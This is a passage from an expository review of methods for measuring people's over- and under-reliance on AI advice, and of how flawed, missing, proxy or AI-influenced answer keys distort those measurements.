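The disclaimer did better on the logic questions, where people followed more of the helpful advice and less of the unhelpful advice. Bo and colleagues summarise this by dividing the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often, and the disclaimer raised it from 1.17 to 1.62. This was the only significant improvement among the 12 comparisons of this ratio that they report, and it didn't recur with the beans, so it needs replicating before anyone concludes that a one-line disclaimer makes people more discerning.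 The ratio can also be high for people who reject nearly all advice. Someone who follows 2% of helpful advice and 1% of unhelpful advice scores 2, while someone who follows 90% and 50% scores 1.8.

#### Choices that a key doesn't settle

Even with a perfect key, researchers have to decide what counts as reliance. For estimates, a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

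If a participant first guesses 300 beans, reads advice of 400 and settles on 350, the weight is 0.5. Bo and colleagues tried several cut-offs for reliance. People relied on the agent in 79.7% of trials when any movement towards the advice counted, and in 32.7% when only near-complete adoption did. The implicit answer reduced over-reliance substantially under the looser cut-off and not at all under the stricter one.

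Questions with more than two options raise another problem, because the participant and the agent can give different wrong answers. This must have happened often on the logic questions, since they had five options and participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out. Bo and colleagues count switching from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance and not switching as correct self-reliance, reasoning that the advice would not have helped. As a result, the two papers' figures for "relative self-reliance" aren't comparable.

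#### When following more looks like an improvement

Interventions that encourage reliance can mislead in the opposite direction. If an AI is right more often than wrong, almost anything that persuades people to follow it more often will tend to raise the share of appropriate decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised that share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the researchers separated the trials by whether the AI was right, they found no sign that the explanations affected people's responses to right and wrong advice differently, and they warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

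*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Participants shown example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those shown feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than those shown no examples.

### How many of the accepted answers are wrong?

People often consult an AI about questions they couldn't answer themselves, so they may have no useful first answer to compare with the advice. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recreated this situation with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school and knew the basics, but most couldn't solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct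 judgment.

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

The study compared five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

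| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 42% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 44% | 56% |
| Argument for | 74% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers, and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell them apart. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, but the reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw the trace judged as many answers correctly as people who saw both sides. By the researchers' own definition, false trust was highest when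 people saw no explanation. They suggest that participants knew too little about the subject to judge an answer shown on its own.

The sample is also small. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 54% and 47% is about seven judgements.

The false-trust rate has a further weakness, which is that it depends heavily on how often the agent is right. If *r* is the agent's reliability, *h* the share of right answers that people accept and *f* the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

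false trust = (1 − *r*)*f* / [(1 − *r*)*f* + *rh*]

For the group that saw only the answers, this gives 47%. If the model had been right on 90% of problems instead of 50%, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would have been 9%. The rate is useful for estimating how many of the answers people accept from a particular agent will be wrong, but a lower rate in another study could simply mean that the agent was more accurate.

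Asking participants for their opinions wouldn't have revealed these problems. Of the four kinds of explanation, they most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but they also accepted the most wrong answers when given that explanation.

### Trust as shared information

In an older proposal, *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) try to measure over-trust with a single number. It compares how closely a person's answers match the agent's answers with how closely they match the correct answers. If they match the agent's more closely, the person is presumably copying the agent's mistakes.

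To measure the match they use mutual information, which is the amount that one set of answers reveals about another, in bits. Dividing it by the average time a person takes to answer gives an information transfer rate, and trust is the ratio of two such rates:

*T* = (information rate between person and agent) / (information rate between person and truth)

A value above 1 means that people trust the agent too much, and a value below 1 means that they rely more on their own judgement. Schmidt and Biessmann want *T* to reflect both what people answer and how long they think, but the time cancels out if both rates use the same average time, as the formula implies.

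For questions with two equally common answers, and errors that fall evenly on both, the mutual information depends only on the rate of agreement, *a*:

*I* = 1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

Suppose a participant agrees with the agent on 90% of questions and with the correct answer on 80%. The formula gives 0.531 bits for the agent and 0.278 bits for the correct answers, so *T* is 0.531/0.278, or about 1.9. Schmidt and Biessmann would read this as over-trust.

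The measure can mislead in some simple cases. If the agent is never wrong, its answers are always the correct ones, so the two rates are equal and *T* is always 1. A person who copies every answer and a person who ignores most of them then both appear perfectly calibrated. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish agreement from disagreement. Someone who agrees with the agent on only 10% of two-option questions is as predictable from its answers as someone who agrees on 90%, so the formula gives 0.531 bits for both. A participant who distrusts the agent so much that she usually picks the opposite answer can seem to over-trust it.

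*T* also changes with the agent's reliability, even when the participant's behaviour stays the same. A participant who copies everything scores 3.6 with an agent that is right 80% of the time and 1.09 with one that is right 99% of the time. *T* therefore depends on the agent as much as on the person, although it makes some sense to worry less about people who copy a better agent.

Miller objects that *T* measures agreement, not reliance. For example, in the experiment in which Schmidt and Biessmann introduced *T*, online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and some saw three highlighted words that pointed towards a model's prediction. *T* was 0.71 without highlights and 1.22 with one of the two highlighting methods, which the researchers took as evidence of over-trust. But the workers never saw the model's predictions and didn't know there was a model. They may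 have placed too much weight on the highlighted words, but it is odd to call this trust in an agent. They were also more accurate with this highlighting method than in any other condition, judging 84.5% of reviews correctly, compared with 78.0% without highlights.

Miller suggests calculating *T* from a delegation experiment instead. That would make it a measure of reliance, but the arithmetical problems would remain.

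### Following wrong advice can be the right decision

All the scores so far treat following advice that turns out to be wrong as a mistake. Fok and Weld dispute this in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow the AI when she is unsure of an answer. On the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, an item-level score will record over-reliance, although she made the best decision she could.

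Their other example is a pair of loan applications with identical details. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. A loan officer who follows the advice both times relies appropriately in one case and over-relies in the other, although she had no information that could distinguish them.

Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person could expect the agent to do better than she would. That depends on what she knows. She may know only the agent's past record, or have learned that it fails on certain kinds of question.

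This changes the conclusion about the participant with 60 disagreements. She followed wrong advice 12 times and rejected right advice 10 times, so under item-level scoring, over-reliance seems to have been her bigger problem. But she gave 38 correct answers, and she would have given 40 if she had followed the agent every time. A researcher who saw only this comparison would conclude that she should have relied on the agent more.

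Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this kind of contradiction by separating two ways to lose points. People can follow the agent too often or too rarely, or they can follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong questions. The method compares a participant's score with what an ideal decision-maker would achieve:

1. The baseline is the score from always following the agent or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is better. Here it is 40.
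2. The benchmark is the best score that anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers, given the information available. If the questions contain enough clues to recognise every mistake, it is 60.
3. The next score belongs to an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the agent exactly as often as the participant did. She followed it 42 times, so the ideal decision-maker would accept all 40 pieces of right advice and 2 pieces of wrong advice, and score 58.
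4. The participant's actual score is 38.

The two points between 60 and 58 are her reliance loss, which comes from following the agent slightly too often. The 20 points between 58 and 38 are her discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is also 20 points here, so hers become 0.1 and 1.0. Because almost all of her loss came from discrimination, helping her to spot the agent's mistakes could improve her result far more than telling her to trust it less.

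Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered LSAT questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People shown explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that over-reliance had cancelled out any benefit. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little, and misjudging which questions to follow it on reduced it far more.

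The method can also show when an experiment is unsuitable. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by overruling it. The study therefore had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together than the AI does alone.

The benchmark is the hardest part to work out because it depends on what people could have known. Suppose the 60 questions had contained no clues about which advice was wrong. The best strategy would then have been to follow the agent all 60 times, and the participant who followed it 42 times would have been under-relying on it. Against a benchmark of 60%, or 36 questions, the same 42 counts as slight over-reliance. Nobody can tell which benchmark is right from her answers and the answer key alone.

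Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit. In experiments with written questions, every text is different, so for the upper limit they in effect assume the ideal decision-maker knows whose answer is right each time. This exaggerates how much a real person could have achieved, and so exaggerates discrimination loss. For the lower limit, they group similar questions and assume the ideal decision-maker knows only how often the agent and the person are right within each group. They report that their conclusions held under both limits.

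## Why are the correct answers so often missing or disputed?

Miller criticizes the item-level design for depending on an answer key, because ground truth is "often not available or not really 'ground' at all". Sometimes there are no answers to put in the key, and sometimes the answers in it don't deserve much confidence. The remedy depends on the cause, since waiting long enough will show whether a forecast was right but not whether a joke is offensive.

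### The answer doesn't exist yet

Suppose an investor follows an agent's prediction about whether a new restaurant will still be open in three years. An experimenter has to wait three years to find out whether the prediction was right, and by then the agent will probably be obsolete. Experimenters can avoid the wait by using old cases, but participants may remember what happened, and a language model's training data may include the outcome.

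The outcome doesn't always show whether a forecast was good, either. If the agent gave the restaurant a 70% chance of staying open and it closed, the forecast wasn't necessarily a bad one. The experimenter would need many such forecasts to see whether things the agent calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

Some medical questions have the same problem. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports on 11 months spent observing how radiology managers at a large American hospital evaluated AI tools. One manager said of cancers that a tool might have missed, "you need at least a year to figure out if they were wrong". The hospital didn't wait that long when it tested two breast-cancer tools. It relied on a single radiologist's opinion for most cases, and used biopsy results or a three-month follow-up where it had them.

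### Only one of the decisions reveals the outcome

A bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes it in the courts and in child welfare. Courts can observe re-arrest only among defendants they released on bail, and child welfare agencies can observe some outcomes only in cases they chose to investigate.

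For research on trust, the missing outcomes do more harm than a smaller sample would, because they hide particular kinds of mistake. Imagine a loan officer who gets advice from an agent:

| Agent's advice | Officer's decision | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| Lend | Lends | Whether the advice was right. If the borrower defaults, the officer over-relied |
| Lend | Refuses | Nothing |
| Refuse | Lends | Whether the advice was right. If the borrower defaults, the officer under-relied |
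| Refuse | Refuses | Nothing |

The bank can discover when its officers follow bad advice to lend, but not when they follow bad advice to refuse a loan. If an agent recommended refusing thousands of reliable borrowers and the officers always obeyed, the bank would never find out.

An experimenter can avoid missing answers by using only past cases in which the court released the defendant or the bank made the loan. Every case then has a known outcome, but a judge or banker picked those people because they seemed safe. Guerdan and colleagues report that models predicting re-arrest do worse on groups that courts have historically denied bail. An agent that is right about 80% of released defendants may therefore be right less often about defendants in general.

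Decisions can also change the outcome. An agent might warn that a student will fail, and the school might then provide a tutor. If the student passes, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the tutoring worked. Nobody can tell which, because nobody can observe how the student would have done without the tutor.

### The key records a substitute

Often every case has a recorded outcome, but that outcome is only a proxy for what people care about. In examples given by Guerdan and colleagues, developers use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and managers' reviews for job performance. Using cost as a proxy for medical need led to racial disparities in access to health resources.

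A poor proxy can make good judgement look like under-reliance. Suppose an agent predicts that a patient will cost little next year and so recommends against extra care. The doctor overrules the agent, knowing that the patient is seriously ill but struggles to get to a clinic. If the patient's costs turn out to be low, then according to the answer key the agent was right and the doctor should have followed its recommendation.

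According to Guerdan and colleagues, studies of tools in real use had found professionals who seemed to rely too little on a model because it predicted the wrong thing. No experiment at that time had tried to separate this justified scepticism from a general dislike of algorithms.

They also reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with AI. In 66 of them, the experimenters treated the recorded label as identical to what the decision-maker cared about, assumed that the person and the AI had the same information, and assumed that the decision didn't affect the outcome. Making these assumptions is not always a flaw. In one experiment, participants estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture, and the recorded number is exactly what everyone wants to know. But the assumptions are doubtful when the task is about bail or medical care.

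More data of the same kind won't expose a bad proxy, because an agent can predict the proxy very well without predicting the outcome that matters. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the oracle test, a thought experiment in which researchers imagine an agent that predicts the recorded label perfectly and ask what worries remain. A perfect predictor of re-arrest would still miss everyone who reoffended without getting caught. Researchers can also check an agent trained on one proxy against several others, such as missed court dates as well as re-arrests. Good results on all of them are some evidence that the proxy is reasonable, although the proxies could share the same fault.

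### The experts disagree

In medicine, the answer key often consists of experts' opinions. Lebovitz and colleagues observed managers, themselves radiologists, who considered five tools with impressive published results. Developers usually reported their results as the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A tool that judges a child's bone age from a hand X-ray scored 0.989, and one that looks for cancer in mammograms scored 0.93.

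None of the five tools met expectations in the hospital's own pilot studies. The managers first blamed the tools, then began to examine the answers they were using to judge them. For the brain-tumour tool, the answer treated as correct was a senior colleague's outline of each tumour. When they put one of these outlines on a screen, they found patchy areas in it and debated at length how each of them would have drawn it. The field had several accepted standards, which gave different results. A manager evaluating the bone-age tool admitted having no idea how consistent or accurate the human experts were.

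Some of the correct answers were a matter of choice. For a tool that picks out urgent chest X-rays, the managers decided to count an enlarged heart as "normal" instead of "abnormal". The same output on the same image could therefore change from right to wrong without anyone learning anything new about the patient.

The study covers one hospital, so it can't establish how often expert labels mislead. The disappointing pilots also don't prove that the developers had exaggerated. The developers of the two breast-cancer tools had checked results against biopsies or, for one tool, against a diagnosis a year later when there was no biopsy. The hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's reading, which is weaker evidence, so some of the tools' apparent errors may have been the radiologist's. The managers seem to have recognised this, since one remarked that the model was wrong in many cases and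 that the radiologist was also wrong in many.

A biopsy can usually settle whether a lump is malignant, but no hospital would biopsy every healthy patient to complete an answer key. A better key for cancer would mostly require money, time and patients' consent. Disagreements about bone age are harder to settle because doctors judge it by comparing an X-ray with pictures in a medical atlas, and different doctors use different atlases. Little further testing could show who is right, so a better key would first require agreement on a standard.

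### The question turns on values

When someone asks an AI agent whether to forgive an unfaithful partner, no test or follow-up period can establish the correct answer. The same is true of far more routine judgements. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, imagine two people labelling the sentence "You're being ridiculous." One always calls it offensive and the other never does, but neither has made a mistake.

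*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places labelling tasks on a scale. Tasks like counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document are at one end, because disagreement means somebody miscounted. Recognising what an unclear photograph shows is in the middle, because clear instructions help but some images are ambiguous. Tasks like identifying sexist language are at the other end, because people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

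Researchers can force labellers to agree on such questions, but that doesn't make the answers correct. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were. They focused so much on getting their labellers to agree that their labels, though consistent, put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights. Few viewers would have accepted that grouping.

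A majority vote on offensive speech records what most of those labellers thought. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes that people's beliefs and identities affect what they find offensive, so other labellers might have voted differently. If a participant rejects the agent's advice because they hold the minority view, it makes little sense to call this under-reliance, so studying trust on these questions requires something other than an answer key.

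### Real disagreement or carelessness?

Labellers also misread instructions, get tired and click the wrong button, even on questions about values. Experimenters want to remove these errors without removing honest differences of opinion. The errors may account for only a minority of the disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences among AI responses. Labellers disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

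Asking more people doesn't necessarily settle the correct answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes research on judging whether one statement follows from another. Although this sounds like a question of logic, disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings, and random error couldn't explain all of the disagreement.

Another approach is to ask the same people again. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four people had labelled 500 pairs of sentences in this way and written down their reasons. Two months later, the four judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written which. If someone rejects her own earlier answer, it was probably a slip. If she stands by it and a colleague rejects it, the two may be applying different standards.

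Chew and colleagues turn this into a statistical test that estimates how much of the variation in approval comes from the question, the person who gave the label, the person judging it, and the particular pairing of labeler and judge. If some questions are hard for everyone and the other sources contribute little, there is probably one right answer that is hard to see. If certain people keep accepting each other's reasoning and rejecting everyone else's, a single answer key would hide a real division.

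Whether a label departed from the consensus depended more on the question than on the labeller, and the odds were about nine times higher for ambiguous questions. Part of that difference arises because the researchers used the labellers' own responses to decide which questions were ambiguous. Four labellers are also too few to show much about how the public divides.

When answers lie on a scale, the size of an error matters too. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes between labels that miss by one category and labels that miss by much more. If the answer key gives a comment 4 out of 5 for rudeness, an experimenter who scores only exact matches will treat an agent's rating of 5 as just as wrong as a rating of 1.

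### Advice that is partly right

All these cases still depend on the assumption that each piece of advice contains one answer. In *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, Liao traces this assumption to the systems researchers mostly studied before chatbots. Those systems classified things, so "good" advice meant correct advice, and a person could only accept or reject it.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get her deposit back. The reply cites the right law, gives the wrong deadline and includes an angry draft letter. She quotes the law, looks up the deadline herself and rewrites the letter in a friendlier tone. This exchange doesn't fit sensibly into a table that classes advice as "right" or "wrong" and the user's response as "followed" or "rejected". An experimenter could score the law and the deadline separately, since both have correct answers. There is no correct answer for the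 letter, and whether it was good advice may depend on the landlord.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* gives a simpler example, in which a user has to choose between two options. A chatbot may argue for both or decline to recommend either. If it recommends one, the user may find its argument convincing and still choose the other, and it isn't clear whether that counts as relying on the chatbot.

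The paper adds that the usual measures assume the correct answer is known. The switch fraction doesn't need a known correct answer, but it requires an initial answer and a definite alternative to switch to. Conversations tend to lack both. The tenant's second question depends on the chatbot's first reply, so after a few exchanges no one can say what she would have thought on her own.

Even a finished piece of text can be good for one person and bad for another. Liao gives the example of a cover letter written by a chatbot. The applicant wants it to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be truthful, and rival applicants may care most about whether using a chatbot is fair. An experimenter who calls the letter good or bad is favoring one of these standards over the others.

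### What does an imperfect key cost?

Where a question does have a correct answer, it is possible to calculate how much damage a faulty key does. Take questions with two options. Let *r* be the agent's reliability and *q* the share of the key's entries that are wrong, and assume for now that the agent's errors and the key's errors are unrelated. There are four possibilities:

| | Key is right | Key is wrong |
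|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | *r*(1 − *q*): scored as right | *rq*: scored as wrong |
| Agent is wrong | (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*): scored as wrong | (1 − *r*)*q*: scored as right |

The bottom-right cell counts as right because there is only one wrong answer, so the agent and the key must agree when both are wrong. With more options, they could give different wrong answers.

The trials scored as agent errors come from two of these cells. In one of them the agent was actually right, so:

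share of apparent errors where the agent was right = *rq* / [*rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)]

If the agent and the key are each right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 questions there will be 90 where only the agent is right and 90 where only the key is. The experimenter sees 180 agent errors, and half of them aren't errors. The share varies a great deal:

| | Key 99% right | Key 95% right | Key 90% right |
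|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 80% right | 4% | 17% | 31% |
| Agent 90% right | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| Agent 98% right | 33% | 72% | 84% |

Once the agent is more reliable than the answer key, most of its apparent errors are errors in the key. A key that was good enough to test a weak agent can therefore be nearly useless for finding a strong agent's mistakes. Experimenters who deliberately pick questions so that half the advice is wrong have the same problem, because they draw the supposedly wrong advice from these apparent errors.

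Errors in the answer key can greatly inflate measured over-reliance. Suppose a participant follows 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. If the agent and the key are each right 90% of the time, half of the advice scored as wrong is actually right, so she will seem to follow 60% of wrong advice. If the agent is right 98% of the time and the key 95%, she will seem to follow 69% of it. Her measured rate for right advice hardly changes, because few of the answers scored as right are actually wrong. She therefore looks much less able to tell right advice from wrong than she is. An experimenter who also uses the key for feedback will tell her that the agent failed on many questions it got right.

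Comparisons between whole agents hold up better. Adding the two cells scored as right gives the agent's measured score, *s*:

*s* = *r*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*)*q* = *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*r*

The *q* at the front is the same for every agent, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another:

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (1 − 2*q*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

With a key that is 90% right, the gap between two agents shrinks by a factor of 0.8. Agents with reliabilities of 90% and 70% score 82% and 66%, so a difference of 20 points looks like 16. The better agent still scores higher, provided the key is right more than half the time. An experimenter who knows *q* can recover the true reliabilities by inverting the formula. They can use the same kind of arithmetic to correct average rates of reliance, but not to identify which pieces of advice were wrong.

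To find those, it helps to check the apparent errors again. In the example with 1,000 questions, a panel of careful experts would need to check only 180. If the panel made no mistakes, it would find 90 of the agent's 100 real errors and miss the 10 where the agent and the key were wrong together.

### When the agent and the key make the same mistakes

The reassuring figure of 10 depends on the errors being unrelated, and there are good reasons to doubt that. An ambiguous question is likely to mislead both the agent and the people who wrote the key. An agent that learned from radiologists' labels may also have learned their systematic errors, and it will appear to be right whenever other radiologists who make the same errors write the key.

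Let *c* be the share of questions on which the agent and the key are both wrong. The agent's score is then:

*s* = *r* − *q* + 2*c*

If the errors are unrelated, *c* is (1 − *r*)*q*, which gives the same result as before. When the agent and the key are both 90% accurate, *c* is 1% and the agent scores 82%. If the agent and the key are instead wrong on exactly the same questions, *c* is 10% and the agent scores 100%. The experimenter would find no wrong advice and so could not observe over-reliance.

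Researchers can create this problem themselves by letting an AI help write the answer key. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested what happens when people review an AI's suggested labels instead of labeling from scratch. The published version covers 350 annotators and about 7,000 annotations.

In the main experiment, people read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people worked on each excerpt, and a theme went into the answer key if at least three of them chose it. Some people worked without help, while others saw suggestions from the language model GPT-4, shown as a list, as a list that disclosed they came from an AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

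When people worked alone, their majority vote included only 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. When they saw the suggestions, it included between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The researchers used both sets of labels to grade GPT-4, with a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's answers were the same both times, but it scored 0.47 against the labels people chose alone and 0.79 against those they chose after seeing its suggestions.

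The suggestions may have improved some labels by pointing out themes that people had overlooked. The annotators working alone didn't agree with one another very well, so their labels weren't a perfect standard either. But if GPT-4 made mistakes, many of them are now likely to be in the answer key. The suggestions didn't save time, though people felt more confident in their answers. Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might be less easily swayed than the online workers they hired.

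Using a different AI to write the answer key may not solve the problem. Llama, another language model, scored 0.44 against the labels of people working alone and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The two models' labels were closer to each other than either model's were to the human majority's, so the models may well share mistakes.

Unrelated errors in the answer key shrink the measured gap between two agents, but errors that the key shares with one agent can reverse it. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time, another 85%, and the key 90%. If all the errors are unrelated, the agents score 74% and 78%. Now suppose the weaker agent helped to write the key, and that agent and the key are both wrong on 6% of questions. The weaker agent's score rises to 82%, above the better agent's 78%. A participant who sensibly prefers the better agent will then seem to trust the wrong one.

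The answer key can also contain the same mistakes that participants make. If radiologists write the key and other radiologists are the participants, both groups may overlook the same faint shadow on an X-ray. If the agent points out the shadow and a participant ignores the advice, she is wrongly credited with resisting an error.

Rechecking the agent's apparent errors won't uncover mistakes it shares with the answer key, because those are scored as correct. The experimenter also has to check a random sample of the advice scored as correct, and the checkers shouldn't see the agent's answers first.

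## What is lost by testing only on questions with known answers?

Most researchers avoid these problems by choosing questions with settled answers. This lets them score every decision, but they learn about trust only on such questions, and often only in an agent whose mistakes they chose themselves.

### How researchers build a checkable task

A suitable question has a definite answer that many participants don't know. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used factual questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, and balanced correct and incorrect AI answers. The researchers warn that people might behave differently on subjects they know enough about to engage with what the AI tells them.

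Many researchers also script the agent. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared an augmented-reality display with a flat map, using a simulated AI that recommended a target in each of eight trials. It suggested the best target five times, a mediocre one twice and the worst one once. Its accuracy was 75%, counting each mediocre suggestion as half correct.

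Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 7 simulated the AI and 15 used real AI systems. A real system can still have an artificial error rate, as Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review classifier did. Twenty of the studies recruited lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do small online jobs), and in about 45% of the 22 studies, the task didn't match the participants' expertise.

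Ready-made advice also leaves out the user's side of the conversation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a study in which members of the public consulted language models about ten medical scenarios, and the errors arose naturally. People using a model identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and did no better than people using their ordinary resources. Much of the problem seems to have arisen in the exchange between person and model, which an experimenter who hands out finished advice would not see.

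### When a simplified task misleads

One way to guarantee an answer key is to ask participants to predict the agent's decision, which the experimenter always knows, even if nobody knows the correct one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether this substitute gives the same results as letting people make the decision themselves, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*.

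The simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and it was right for 75% of the plates. It explained each judgement either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the other, people judged the food themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw explanations.

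Of the people predicting, 58% trusted the AI that showed similar plates more, while 65% of those deciding for themselves trusted the AI that listed ingredients more. But when the AI was wrong, participants got only 48% of answers right with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers suspect that the difference comes from effort, because people predicting the AI's decision have to study its explanation, while people judging the food can skip it and accept the advice. When the researchers asked 11 other people to think aloud while deciding, 8 preferred the similar plates, as most people in the prediction task had. Having to talk may have made them examine the explanations more carefully, though 11 people are too few to establish this.

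The experiments are a good reason to distrust prediction tasks, but they aren't evidence against answer keys, because both tasks had an answer key. Even the "actual" task used scripted errors, and participants didn't have to eat the food.

Jesus and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to review online purchases, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were much less accurate when they saw a model's risk score, but explanations of the score recovered much of the lost accuracy. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested the same analysts in conditions closer to their real work. This time 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, matching the actual rate, and the analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The study also measured the money lost through wrong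 decisions.

This time the score raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, and the explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. Explanations based on irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a purchase's timestamp, did about as well as real ones.

Amarasinghe and colleagues think the fraud rate may be part of the reason, since analysts who expect little fraud could misjudge a set that is half fraudulent. But they changed several things at once and had only three analysts, so they can't say how much the fraud rate mattered. Accuracy also means something different at the new rate, because someone who approved every purchase would catch no fraud but still be 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts did in any condition.

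### Better agents make fewer mistakes to study

An experimenter needs wrong advice to observe over-reliance, but current models give little of it on questions that ordinary people can check. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) compiled 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They included only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Even so, the best five of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

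At 97% accuracy, a model would make one or two mistakes on average in a set of 50 questions. To give each participant 20 pieces of wrong advice, an experimenter would need about 670 questions. The model would probably make even fewer mistakes on ordinary questions that nobody had selected to trip it up.

The experimenter could instead run a model many times and collect its real mistakes. Even the best five models averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every closely related version of a question. But 73% of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues recorded involved visual perception, so an experiment built from them would mostly test whether people trust what an AI sees in a picture they can see for themselves.

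AI models have made many mistakes on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes puzzles such as counting tangled loops, on which three people averaged 96% and the best of six models scored 11%. Newer models have since replaced those six. Even if the new ones fail just as often, a person who can easily count the loops has little need to trust a model's count.

Agents make more mistakes on harder questions, but lay participants can't judge the advice on those questions, and the answer key is less certain. As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes on questions that people can check, so experimenters who want to keep using those questions increasingly have to plant the errors.

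### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

A planted error may be more obvious than a real one, or occur on a different kind of question. Evidence is mixed on how much this matters. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave an AI lower ratings when it missed people who were easy to see or in danger. If an experimenter planted only misses of that kind, participants would rate the system lower than one that made the same number of excusable misses.

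Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found little sign of this in people's willingness to use a tool. Their 577 participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid 23 cents on average after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

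Average bids fell with the number of failures, from 27 cents after one to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had worked as often for participants as in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Participants therefore adjusted their bids in the right direction but only slightly, perhaps because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted that they could.

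### Does a high error rate teach suspicion?

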